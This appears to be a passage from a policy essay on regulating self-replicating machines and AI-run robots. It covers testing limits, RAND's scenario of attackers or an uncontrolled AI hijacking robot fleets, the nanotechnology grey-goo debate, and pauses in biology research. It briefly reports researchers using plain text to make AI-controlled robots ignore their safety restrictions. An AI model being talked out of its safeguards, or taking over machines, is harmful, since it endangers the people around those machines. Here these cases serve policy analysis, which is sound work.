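Regulators would prefer to find such faults before anyone gets hurt. For rare failures, this is often impossible even in principle. Suppose a machine has a constant chance p of causing a disaster in each hour of operation. The chance that it gets through n hours without one is about e^(−pn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than p, testers need this chance to be at most 5%, which gives:

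n ≈ 3/p

To show that a household robot seriously injures someone less than once in a million hours, testers would need three million hours without a serious injury. A thousand robots working ten hours a day would take 300 days. If the maker updated the AI model every month, it would be on the tenth version before the first had completed this test.

Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report, and found that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12 and a half years. Regulators instead let the cars carry passengers before anyone could prove this, in a few cities at first, and watched the crash reports.

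Engineers would need three million trials without an escape to show that a machine able to multiply has less than a one-in-a-million chance of escaping per trial, and a single escape during testing might be disastrous. They would have to argue from the machine's design instead, much as physicists argued from theory in 1942.

Robots that run on general AI models are hard to test. Engineers can map an older robot's limited set of movements, but a robot that plans from a spoken instruction can meet more situations than anyone can list. According to Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, no factory bench test can predict what such a robot's model will do with an unfamiliar object in an untidy kitchen. He and his colleagues used ordinary text to persuade several AI-controlled robots to ignore their safety restrictions, without tampering with the hardware. The same robots had refused plainly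 harmful requests, so they would have passed a simple test.

*Embodied AI* reports that developers increasingly rely on statistics and repeated demonstrations of safe behaviour because they can't test every case. Such evidence is useful for ordinary accidents but much weaker against an attacker, who will look for the cases the tests missed, however rare they are.

Barez would keep a robot's safety mechanisms separate from its AI. A robot could have zones around people that its arms can't enter, and a physical emergency brake that works even if the model fails. This is the best available idea for certifying such robots, because a tester can check a simple brake much more thoroughly than a large model. But Barez points out that pouring boiling water takes the same movement whether the water goes into a mug or onto a child's hand. A limit on speed or force would allow both, so someone still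 has to test whether the robot understands what it is doing, at least well enough to notice the child.

### RAND's plan for hijacked fleets

Standards for collisions also don't account for someone deliberately causing one. In a September 2025 paper for RAND, Vermeer and colleagues worry that an attacker could use artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could do any intellectual task a person can do, to take over robots already working in homes, streets and ports. Each robot would then secretly work for the attacker while the people around it still trusted it.

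The damage would depend on the attacker. One criminal might use a few robots to stalk or attack people. An organised group could conduct a campaign of terror. A hostile state, or an AI that nobody controlled, might coordinate robots across a country. In the worst example Vermeer and colleagues give, an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach endangers a million people and disrupts a third of America's container shipping. They also fear that robots from Chinese companies could give China's government access if those companies dominated the market.

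This is a scenario, not a forecast. It would require very large numbers of robots, much more capable than today's, with a weakness that many of them share. The shared weakness matters because ten million robots from 50 makers, with different software, would be much harder to take over than ten million that run on one model.

Vermeer and colleagues arrange their remedies as a pyramid with three layers:

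- At the base is safe design. Robots should fail gradually, move to a safe place if they malfunction, and have people monitoring the hazardous steps.
- In the middle is security, both against tampering with the hardware and against attacks on the software.
- At the top are law and regulation, including liability, compulsory standards and outright bans.

The EU's Machinery Regulation already requires some of the middle layer. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to make the machine dangerous, and machines must keep evidence of changes to their software.

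The paper also gives nine examples of possible restrictions for mobile robots and says that real rules would have to deal with the trade-offs.

| Aim | Possible restriction |
|---|---|
| Keep AGI out of the controls | No AGI in the software that controls a robot |
| | No AGI building or installing that software without direct human approval |
| Make a takeover harder | No wireless signals except from authorised sources |
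| | Software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station |
| Let people intervene | A secure wireless link for authorised human controllers |
| | Receivers for signals that tell robots to keep away from people or places |
| | Safe shutdown modes that people can trigger remotely |
| | A beacon that announces the robot's position and status |
| Limit the damage | Lower speed, range of motion or force for some jobs |

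Requiring a cable for software updates would slow the spread of a malicious update. If each robot updates while charging once a day, and charging times are spread evenly over the day, it would take 24 hours to reach the whole fleet. An operator who noticed within an hour could stop it when it had reached about 4% of the robots. But a repair would take as long to spread, and Cruise's software recall shows why a maker might want to reach every machine at once. A regulator could allow an immediate wireless stop command and require a cable for everything else.

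Some of the other restrictions conflict with one another. The human controllers' link, the keep-away signals and the remote shutdown all need receivers, and each receiver must itself be protected. A ban on AGI would need a test for AGI, and nobody has agreed on one. Restricting hardware might be easier. Vermeer and colleagues suggest giving each robot only the sensors, strength and computing power its job requires, and having the manufacturer justify anything more. An inspector can open a robot and see whether it contains a powerful computer, although a robot could still get its instructions from a model running elsewhere.

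The paper supports a few outright bans. It would prohibit producing or selling weaponised, generally capable, AGI-enabled robots for any civilian use, and would keep even simple robots out of places such as military command centres. It also suggests banning fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, if the benefits can't justify the extreme risk. For robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing to run AGI, it allows for either bans in sensitive places or careful regulation, because a complete ban would give up too much.

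Vermeer and colleagues doubt that broader bans would work. Governments and companies would have to agree that a ban was necessary, and they may usually expect the robots to be worth the risk. Malicious builders would ignore a ban, and legitimate companies might follow its wording but evade its purpose. Inspectors might be unable to keep up with millions of robots. These objections are strong against a worldwide moratorium on capable robots but weaker against a ban on foraging replicators, which no company needs for its business. Even then, a secret laboratory would be hard to find.

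None of the nine restrictions deals with robots that build robots. The ban on autonomous production of hazardous materials comes closest, and a regulator could extend it to factories that make most of their own parts.

### Researchers who want stronger rules

RAND's paper argues fairly confidently that existing good practice, properly applied, could handle the risks of most robots. In *Embodied AI*, Jared Perlo and four co-authors do not share that confidence, and their main objection is that regulators have no way to certify a robot that moves between homes, shops and schools. They think it unrealistic to expect existing laboratories, which test materials and locking mechanisms, to assess an AI system. There are also few good benchmarks for robots, and the rules on monitoring them after sale are vague.

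One proposal would require robots to be certified before they go into public use. Each robot would come with a document describing how developers trained its model, where the robot may operate and how it performed in safety tests. Robots would also carry recorders, like the black boxes in aircraft, that preserve data from the minutes before an accident. Such recorders would have helped in the Cruise case, but cameras that record people's homes would create a serious privacy problem.

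Perlo and his colleagues want governments to build on existing rules, and they don't propose a moratorium. But they mention a stricter option, which is to allow only robots with a quantitative proof of safety. Nobody can yet provide such a proof for a robot run by a general AI model, so this standard would in practice be a moratorium on those robots until someone could prove them safe. It would probably be too strict for a robot that folds laundry, but it is much easier to defend for a machine that could copy itself in the open.

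They also ask whether governments should let such robots build others, and leave the question unanswered.

### Where the assumptions hold

Safety standards rely on four assumptions that are true of nearly every machine now on sale. A failure in one machine doesn't spread to others. A person or company is responsible for the machine. Testers can learn how it will behave before people use it. If the testers are wrong, the maker can recall it.

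| | Failures are local | A maker is answerable | Behaviour can be tested | Units can be recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Robots built from supplied modules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B. Factories that need outside parts | While people control the parts | Yes, the owner | Mostly, if copies stay the same | While people can find and stop them |
| C. Fleets on one AI model | No | Yes, but several companies may dispute it | Only in part | Yes, unless an attacker controls the link |
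| D. Foraging replicators | No | Perhaps not | Not safely in the open | No |

Case A needs little beyond existing rules. If a company sold the Columbia robot, it could count the modules, test them and take them back.

Case B fits the law fairly well. Under the Machinery Regulation, a maker must be a person or a legal entity, such as a company, and someone who builds a machine for their own use counts as its maker. If an owner's factory built a second factory for the owner's use, the owner would therefore be responsible for the second factory as its maker. Every copy would have to comply with the regulation before it started work and would need its own identification. This would give regulators a register of copies, at least from owners who followed the rules.

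The European Union could also make the assessment stricter without passing a new law, because the Commission can add categories to the list of machines that need an outside assessor. In deciding whether to add one, the Commission must consider whether the harm could be reversed and how many people it could affect. One ground for adding a category is that existing methods can't assess a new technology reliably, which seems true of self-copying factories. The Commission must also look at accident data from at least the previous four years. There would be none for a machine that nobody has built, but the Commission may consider other evidence.

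Case B still has two weaknesses. If a copying error changes a factory's design, no person has modified it, so the rule that makes the modifier responsible for a new assessment doesn't clearly apply. And the owner's responsibility offers little protection if the owner goes bankrupt while the factories keep running. A regulator could address both by requiring inspectors to approve each generation before the suppliers release more chips. This would also slow the factories' growth, which is much of the aim.

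In case C, certifying one robot at a time does not show what happens if a million make the same mistake at once. Responsibility is also less clear because the user, the robot's maker and the model's developer could each blame another. Barez notes that nobody has yet tested existing liability laws in such cases. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses this problem for cars by making an authorised company legally responsible while the car drives itself. Governments could require the same for every fleet of robots, and could approve updates in stages so that a fault could be found in a thousand robots before it reaches a million.

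Responsibility for a robot is hardest to assign when no company made it. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, point out that robotics relies heavily on freely available designs and software, and that a motivated individual can already build a mobile weapon from these and ordinary parts. They want roboticists to assess how others could misuse their work before they publish it. Depending on the risk, researchers might release the work in stages, limit access to trusted users, or withhold it altogether. Withholding one dangerous design is a moratorium on a very small scale, and would restrict far less research than stopping a whole field. It would suit the instructions for a foraging replicator, because a single published file might be enough for someone else to build one.

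Case D breaks nearly every assumption, and European product law fits it poorly in other ways too. The Machinery Regulation defines risk in terms of injury and damage to health, and its specific requirements for protecting the environment apply only to machines that spread pesticides. A replicator that consumed a forest without hurting anyone would fall largely outside both. The Regulation also exempts machines specially built for research and used temporarily in laboratories. That exemption is reasonable for the Columbia robot, but it would also cover the first foraging replicator.

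Righetti and Boulanin note that in biology and nuclear science, governments regulate who may do certain research, where they may do it and whether they may publish it. Robotics has no equivalent rules. To prevent an accident with a foraging replicator, governments will need rules that apply in the laboratory, before there is a product to certify.

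## The dispute over self-replicating nanotechnology, 1986 to 2006

For 20 years, a small group of engineers, programmers and lawyers argued about whether governments should allow foraging replicators, though no government has ever had to decide. Some wanted a moratorium, some wanted design rules, and several ended up supporting both.

### From Drexler's warning to Joy's call to stop

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", microscopic machines that could build almost anything, including more assemblers, by placing molecules one at a time. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" might spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days, a danger that people came to call the grey goo problem.

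According to Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, Drexler at first kept quiet about nanotechnology because he feared where it might lead. He soon realised that other people could have the same idea, and decided it would be better to steer the work than to hide it. In the late 1980s he started the Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation meant to prepare society for nanotechnology.

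Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reread Drexler's book in 1999 and decided that the dangers were greater than Drexler had thought. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote that a bomb blows up only once, but one self-copying robot can become many. Building an atomic bomb had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas Joy feared that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He thought the breakthrough needed for assemblers was quite likely within 20 years.

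Joy concluded that people might have to give up some research entirely, even if some patients died for lack of better technology. *The Ethics of Nanotechnology* (Khushf, 2004) reports that the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama also called for a moratorium, and that the ETC Group, an environmental organisation, wanted to halt the research altogether. But most of what scientists called nanotechnology did not involve assemblers, and Khushf found only one company, Zyvex, whose stated goal was to build them. A pause on the whole field would have stopped work on drugs and electronics to prevent a machine that few people were trying to build.

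### What Freitas proposed

Robert Freitas of Zyvex made a much narrower proposal in the same month as Joy's essay. He asked for "an immediate international moratorium on all artificial life experiments implemented as nonbiological hardware", and defined artificial life, for this purpose, as autonomous foraging replicators. He exempted purely biological organisms, which American research guidelines already covered, and software simulations, which he considered essential preparation. He also pointed out that engineers already knew of "inherently safe" ways to replicate.

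None of the laboratory robots built since then would have broken this moratorium, because people supplied their parts. The lunar factory Freitas had helped design is a harder case, since it would have dug its materials out of open ground and eventually run by itself. He presumably didn't mean to forbid it, so the definition needed refining.

Freitas also wanted satellites to watch the Earth for unexplained hot spots, and a long-term research programme on defences. Together with the simulations, these measures gave people something to learn during the moratorium. But he didn't say what findings would be enough to end it. It might reasonably have ended when simulations showed that a design could not survive outdoors, or when the defences were ready.

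### The objections

The first detailed criticism came within weeks, on an internet mailing list. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, the programmer Hal Finney (2000) complained that Freitas had made grey goo look too easy to handle. He pointed out that the reassuring estimates assumed replicators that wasted more energy than ordinary plants. If they gave off a tenth as much heat, one of Freitas's warning periods would shrink from seven months to about three weeks. Freitas had also imagined defenders able to inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth once a year, which would require far better technology than he assumed the attackers had. Finney did not discuss the moratorium, but his criticisms make a moratorium look more necessary.

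Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI associated with the Foresight Institute, agreed with Finney but objected to the moratorium. Yudkowsky (2000) wrote in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* that calling for one might cause a fuss in the media and lead to a ban on all nanotechnology. He expected nanotechnology to produce frightening fighter jets long before grey goo, so people would be demanding moratoria by then anyway. He thought voluntary guidelines were good enough in the meantime. His fear of a ban was reasonable just after Joy's essay, but his argument for waiting relied on the jets arriving first to give a warning.

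The fullest legal case against prohibition came from Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee. Reynolds thought that a ban on nanotechnology would face four problems:

- Definition. A ban on assemblers alone would permit research that led almost all the way to them, while a wider ban would catch chip-making and much of biotechnology.
- Concealment. Researchers mostly used computers and microscopes, which laboratories often built themselves, so inspectors would have nothing as conspicuous as a uranium plant to look for.
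- Bureaucracy. Officials would have to approve any research that came close to the forbidden kind.
- Perfection. A few secret projects could do as much harm as many, so the ban would have to work everywhere.

The problems of definition and bureaucracy are much less serious for Freitas's moratorium than for one on nanotechnology, because foraging replicators are easier to define and few honest researchers work on anything close to them. Concealment is a problem for both moratoriums. Reynolds's position on foraging replicators was fairly close to Freitas's. He accepted that a moratorium on specific aspects of nanotechnology might one day be appropriate, and he wanted safety rules to keep replicators inside the laboratory and prevent any that escaped from reproducing.

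Some scientists thought the argument was premature. Khushf reports that Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, accused Drexler of living in a pretend world where atoms go wherever a computer program sends them. If Smalley was right, Freitas's moratorium would have prevented nothing, though it would also have had almost no downside.

### The Foresight Guidelines

The voluntary guidelines that Yudkowsky preferred began at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Drexler and Reynolds attended, and Freitas later reviewed the draft. Joy also took part after his essay appeared and suggested requiring developers to have insurance.

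The central rule in the 2000 version of the Foresight Institute's guidelines is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". Evolution is only "discouraged", as is mutation outside sealed laboratories. This is a weakness, because a replicator that could evolve might lose whatever stopped it from replicating in the wild. Under other rules, developers should keep copied instructions free of errors and make every replicator traceable.

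One rule would require machines to encrypt their own blueprints. Bostrom, and later Ellery and Eiben, suggested encryption as a practical way to make copying errors fatal. With a suitable encryption method, a single error turns the whole blueprint into nonsense when the machine decodes it. Engineers would have to choose the method carefully, since many common ciphers would scramble only a short stretch around the error.

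The Guidelines were voluntary. By the final version, described in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), they had become a set of scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments rated their own compliance from 0 to 5. A partial score makes sense for staff training, for example, but not for a rule that a replicator must never survive outdoors. Neil Jacobstein, who led the revisions, saw professional ethics as a first line of defence and hoped later versions would be specific enough to become law, perhaps with certified laboratories and random inspections.

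Freitas and Merkle record that Zyvex endorsed the Guidelines in June 2000, and that its president wanted funding agencies, including military ones, to require a pledge of adherence. The endorsement probably didn't restrict Zyvex's business much, since a machine that consumes the natural environment has no obvious customers. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of whether self-replicating machines needed safety standards. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

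### Keeping the instructions outside the machine

Freitas and the Foresight Institute both recommended the broadcast architecture. In von Neumann's scheme, every machine carries a tape that describes it. The broadcast architecture removes the tape:

1. A computer outside the machines holds the only complete description.
2. The computer transmits encrypted instructions one at a time, such as "attach the next part".
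3. Every machine in range decodes each instruction and carries it out, so thousands of machines can build thousands of copies in step.
4. Each finished copy has a receiver but no description of itself, and it waits for the next broadcast.

A machine that escapes the transmitter's range therefore can't reproduce, and the operator can stop all copying by switching the transmitter off. Errors in the instructions also can't accumulate over generations, because every generation works from the same original. A machine that misreads an instruction may build a faulty copy, but it doesn't pass on the misread instruction.

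In this design, a mistake in the central description reaches every machine at once, much like a bad software update in a large fleet of robots. Someone who stole the encryption key could send other instructions, or could record a full broadcast and build a machine that stored it. That machine would no longer need the broadcast to copy itself.

### Making the machine depend on a "vitamin"

The vitamin architecture controls materials instead of instructions. It works like this:

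1. The designers choose a part or fuel that every copy needs, that the machines can't make and that doesn't exist in nature.
2. The operator supplies it in doses, each enough for one copy.
3. When the doses run out, copying stops, however much other material is lying around.

If one machine starts with 1,000 doses and each copy uses one, there can never be more than 1,001 machines. A machine that escapes with five doses can leave at most five descendants. These limits hold however fast the machines copy themselves, which makes this a very attractive safeguard against machines that multiply too fast for anyone to respond.

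The limit fails if the machines find a substitute for the vitamin or learn to make it. A fuel is a better vitamin than a part because machines stop entirely without fuel but can keep operating if they lack only a part for their offspring.

Engineers could use both architectures together, so that copying errors would have to get past both. Like Ellery and Eiben's majority voting, the combination doesn't protect against deliberate changes, and Jacobstein concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary can get around most such controls.

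### Is a ban useless if it is only 99.99% effective?

Deliberate misuse is also the basis of the best-known argument against a ban. In 2000 the Foresight Institute accepted that a completely effective ban might, in theory, avoid the risks of nanotechnology, but argued that a 99.99% effective ban "would result" in development by the 0.01% who ignored it. Reynolds made the same argument with a figure of 99.999%, and added that rogue states would then have a monopoly on the technology while everyone else lacked countermeasures. By 2006 Jacobstein had changed "would result" to "could result".

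He was right to soften it. Suppose some teams would try to build a foraging replicator if it were legal, and a ban cuts each team's chance of going ahead to one in 10,000.

| Teams that would try | Chance that a team succeeds if it goes ahead | Chance of at least one replicator, no ban | Chance of at least one replicator, with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1% | Almost 100% | 1% |
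| 100 | 1% | 63% | 0.01% |

The argument works well only in the first row, where there are thousands of teams and any team that tries will succeed. If the machine is hard to build, a ban can prevent nearly all of the danger even if some teams break it.

A better objection is that law-abiding teams would be the first to give up under a ban, and people who wanted a weapon would be the most likely to continue. A ban that stopped 99.99% of all teams might therefore stop a much smaller share of the dangerous ones. But voluntary standards have the same problem. A low score on a scorecard won't stop someone willing to break an international ban, and some people who would obey a law might ignore a guideline.

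Jacobstein thought replicators would be harder to control than nuclear weapons, because bomb-makers need scarce materials, while a replicator could be made mostly of carbon. But the abundance of carbon doesn't make a replicator easy to build. Freitas and Merkle quote a list of requirements from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which studied the technology's risks. A grey goo machine would have to be tiny and still be able to move around, protect itself from chemicals and sunlight, carry and read its own blueprints, break down whatever it found, and turn the result into copies of itself.

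Opponents of a ban often argued both that grey goo was extremely difficult to make and that someone would make it despite a ban. These claims are hard to reconcile. As long as the machine is difficult to build, few people who evade a ban will succeed, so the ban is valuable. If it becomes easy to build, neither a ban nor guidelines will be enough, and people will need defences.

### Freitas and Merkle against a general ban

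In 2004, Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle argued that attempts to block research into molecular nanotechnology would make the world more dangerous. They held that such attempts would fail, and would mostly slow down the responsible groups that might otherwise develop defences.

To support this, they quote Reynolds on a British law of 1875 that barred private experiments with explosives and rockets. He says that, as a result, German missiles bombarded London and not the other way around. This is a poor example because the German army paid for those missiles, and it isn't clear that British hobbyists would have found a defence against them.

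The concern about countermeasures is more serious, but it holds only if they can arrive in time. Finney thought they would come much too late. Joy called the defence Freitas had proposed "so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone deploying it. If defence is harder than attack, speeding up the whole field may just make an attack come sooner.

Freitas still supported a moratorium, however. In the same chapter, he and Merkle call for a carefully targeted moratorium or an outright legal ban on the most dangerous systems, with lighter rules for safer ones. They compare this to the way governments regulate explosives, letting anyone buy a highway flare but allowing only specialists to get plastic explosives.

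Elsewhere in the book, Freitas and Merkle go further than Freitas had in 2000, when his proposed moratorium covered only foraging replicators. They would prohibit any mechanical replicator that could survive mutation or evolve, or that competed with living things for resources. The 2000 proposal would have allowed a machine that could evolve but used only supplied materials. The stricter rule closes that gap, which matters because such a machine might evolve into a forager. Freitas's stricter position on dangerous replicators is consistent with his argument against banning the wider field.

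### Factories that do without replicators

Also in 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a paper that removed much of the reason for building free-living replicators. The Foresight Institute explained that Drexler's early designs had followed biology and had therefore concentrated on machines that reproduce. Later work led to a very different approach. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) wrote that systems that don't copy themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things from molecules.

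Such a factory would contain many machines, each doing one job. The smallest would join molecules into blocks, larger ones would join the blocks into parts, and so on up to a finished product. Jacobstein says that a machine removed from this factory would be as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket.

A manufacturer has no use for the extra equipment that a free-living replicator would need to survive outdoors. The factory could still contribute to very fast growth by making the parts for a second factory, as in case B, but none of its machines would need to be able to live independently.

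This strengthens the case for a narrow ban. In the worked example about when to wait, it reduces the benefit of a foraging replicator to almost zero, so even a small chance of a large loss is a good reason not to build one. Phoenix and Drexler drew this conclusion themselves, writing that the construction of anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine "can and should be prohibited". The case for a moratorium on all nanotechnology weakened, because people could apparently have the benefits without the most dangerous machine.

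Finney had suspected the Foresight Institute of playing down grey goo for political reasons, and the institute, which was founded to promote the careful development of nanotechnology, did have an interest in calming people. But the engineering argument doesn't depend on the institute's motives. It would fail only if someone found a valuable job that a free-living replicator could do but a factory's products could not.

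### A machine that never arrived

Joy had expected the breakthrough by 2020, but no one had built an assembler by then. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024) report in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* that researchers could instead fold DNA into microscopic boxes and gears, and make electronic parts by manipulating silicon surfaces atom by atom. Scaling up was still a huge obstacle. The earlier writing about extreme risks had little effect on this research, which had gone in another direction.

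The absence of grey goo is no evidence that the Guidelines worked, because there was nothing for them to restrain. It doesn't refute the 99.99% argument either, since there was no ban for a rogue state to break. The delay does show the danger of ending a pause on a fixed date, because a 20-year moratorium that began in 2000 would have expired before anyone had a machine to test. Slow progress so far is also a weak guide to the next 20 years, because Shvydun and colleagues think AI and atomic-scale manufacturing will probably speed each other up.

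Engineers could test the safeguards before assemblers exist by using larger robots that build copies of themselves from supplied modules. They could let the instructions change slightly from one copy to the next and see whether the robots ever stop depending on a broadcast or a vitamin. If that happened, the experimenters could stop supplying modules.

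## What happened to moratoria in biology and on autonomous weapons

No government has tried a moratorium on self-copying robots, but scientists and diplomats have proposed pauses on other things that could multiply or be hard to recall. Biologists put off some genetic experiments in 1974 and agreed to resume most of them seven months later. The United States stopped funding certain virus research in 2014, resumed in 2017 and stopped again in 2025. Since 2024, leading biologists have asked everyone not to create mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. A UN expert proposed a pause on autonomous weapons in 2013, but it never began.

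### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. They usually copied the result, called recombinant DNA, by putting it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* traces concern about this work to the biologist Robert Pollack, who feared that tumour genes from a virus his colleague Paul Berg was working with might get into these bacteria and endanger laboratory workers. Berg couldn't rule this out, so he postponed his experiments. In 1973 another team gave *E. coli* a gene for resisting the antibiotic tetracycline, and alarmed scientists asked the National Academy of Sciences to investigate.

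The Academy turned to Berg, and in July 1974 he, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new toxins or new kinds of antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They admitted that nobody had demonstrated the danger and that the pause would delay some worthwhile research.

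The pause could end once scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate methods for preventing the molecules from spreading. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, to set up a committee to oversee research on the hazards, and it called for an international meeting early the next year. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that all of them observed the pause.

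About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* states that little was known about how well laboratory bacteria survive outdoors, and even less about whether the added DNA would help them. The participants ended the pause without having shown that the organisms were harmless, because they had realised that they could contain them by creating bacteria with very little ability to multiply outside a laboratory.

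Most experiments could go ahead if the containment matched the estimated risk. The participants kept a few on hold, including those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs, and those with cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

In 1976 the NIH turned these ideas into guidelines with four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to a laboratory with airlocks and showers (P4), and three levels of biological containment. At the middle biological level, EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. At the highest, EK3, researchers had to check that survival rate by feeding the bacteria to animals.

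A litre of dense *E. coli* culture contains about a trillion bacteria, so even at a survival rate of one in 100 million, around 10,000 might survive a spill. This is a good reason to have a separate rule for large cultures, as the Asilomar participants did. A regulator of self-copying machines would likewise need to test each design and limit the number of machines.

The NIH relaxed the guidelines over the following years as laboratories gained experience and the dangers did not appear, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). Later versions of the guidelines are still in force. In August 2026, the NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards but require less paperwork for low-risk research.

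Scientists complied partly out of professional duty, but also because the NIH funded the vast majority of the projects and could withhold its money. No such funder backed the Foresight Guidelines on nanotechnology.

The episode is good evidence that a pause can be short, cause little disruption and be lifted. The paused experiments would probably not have caused a catastrophe anyway, so the episode doesn't show that a pause can prevent one.

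### Historians who dispute the Asilomar model

Scientists often cite Asilomar as proof that they can regulate themselves. In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) use the history of the first NIH guidelines to argue that effective self-regulation is feasible, though they concede that more recent events seem to be evidence against it.

Other scholars are less impressed by Asilomar. The historian Luis Campos, who helped to organise its 50th anniversary meeting, told Connecticut Public (2025) that it had become a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in all kinds of ways. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that scientists who govern themselves may win the public's acquiescence for a while, but that this has bred distrust in the long run. Shobita Parthasarathy thinks the conference may have made it harder for scientists to take the concerns of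 people around the world seriously (Ford School of Public Policy, *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South*, 2025).

The scientists also had a selfish reason to act. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later admission that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". The motive doesn't make their precautions any worse, but it may explain why they asked mostly about laboratory accidents and much less about how industry and agriculture might use the technology. Robot makers could likewise offer a short pause on their own terms to head off a law.

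Hurlbut and Parthasarathy object mainly to who made the decision, and they could be right even though the pause worked. Their objection would be much stronger for a foraging replicator than for a robot in a warehouse, because an escaped replicator could affect people who had no say in building it.

Historians also argue that American scientists did not manage everything alone. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) shows that a European organisation of molecular biologists helped to shape the guidelines on both continents. On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT.

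The National Library of Medicine says that none of the legal controls proposed in the 1970s became law. This is hard to reconcile with *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), which describes how local laws on recombinant DNA multiplied in the Boston area even as fear of the technology faded. Biotechnology companies and their investors supported these laws because they wanted predictable rules. The area now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. One region can't prove that regulation helps an industry, but it is a good counterexample to the claim that binding rules must drive companies away.

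### American funding for research on dangerous viruses

Some virologists do gain-of-function research, in which they deliberately make viruses more harmful or more contagious. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters hoped such work would show which natural viruses were most likely to cause a pandemic, while critics feared that a laboratory accident would start one.

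In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new experiments of this kind on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy for reviewing such experiments. Officials could meet that condition without learning whether the experiments were safe. They did commission a long study of the risks and benefits from a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, which finished it in 2016.

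The government lifted the pause in December 2017. The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reports that the most dangerous proposals would need an extra review before they could be funded.

Critics say neither the pause nor the review did much. Reason reports that the NIH kept funding gain-of-function work on SARS-like coronaviruses in Wuhan, China, during the pause, and that the later review panel examined only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. NIH officials have denied that the Wuhan work met the official definition of gain-of-function research. Either way, the dispute shows that a pause can easily fail if the agency funding the research also decides what the pause covers.

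President Trump ordered a second stop in May 2025. According to the University of Maine, the NIH ended its support for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" and countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended support elsewhere at least until a new policy took effect. The order allowed 120 days to write the policy, but the government released it in July 2026, almost 11 months late, which prolonged the wait for researchers whose support was suspended.

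The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) permanently bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Before a project that might involve such research can receive funding, an independent body must review it, usually within 90 days. Researchers classify their own proposals, but the body may audit up to a quarter of those they declare harmless. If an experiment turns out to be dangerous after it has begun, the researchers must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Researchers who don't could lose federal funding for up to five years.

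This last rule would be worth adopting for robots. Engineers who let self-copying machines evolve can't always predict what the machines will be able to do, so they need to know in advance what should make them stop the work.

The policy only encourages laboratories without federal money to follow similar rules, which leaves a large gap. The government says it would need new legislation to stop all such research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which thinks the policy's categories are too broad and will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training, so he is in effect asking for standards instead of a ban.

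The 2025 suspension stays in force until each agency has issued its own guidance and the new reviews are in place. The policy gives agencies until January 2027 to do this.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. Life makes its proteins almost entirely from left-handed building blocks and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Chemists can already make some mirror molecules, but nobody has made a mirror organism.

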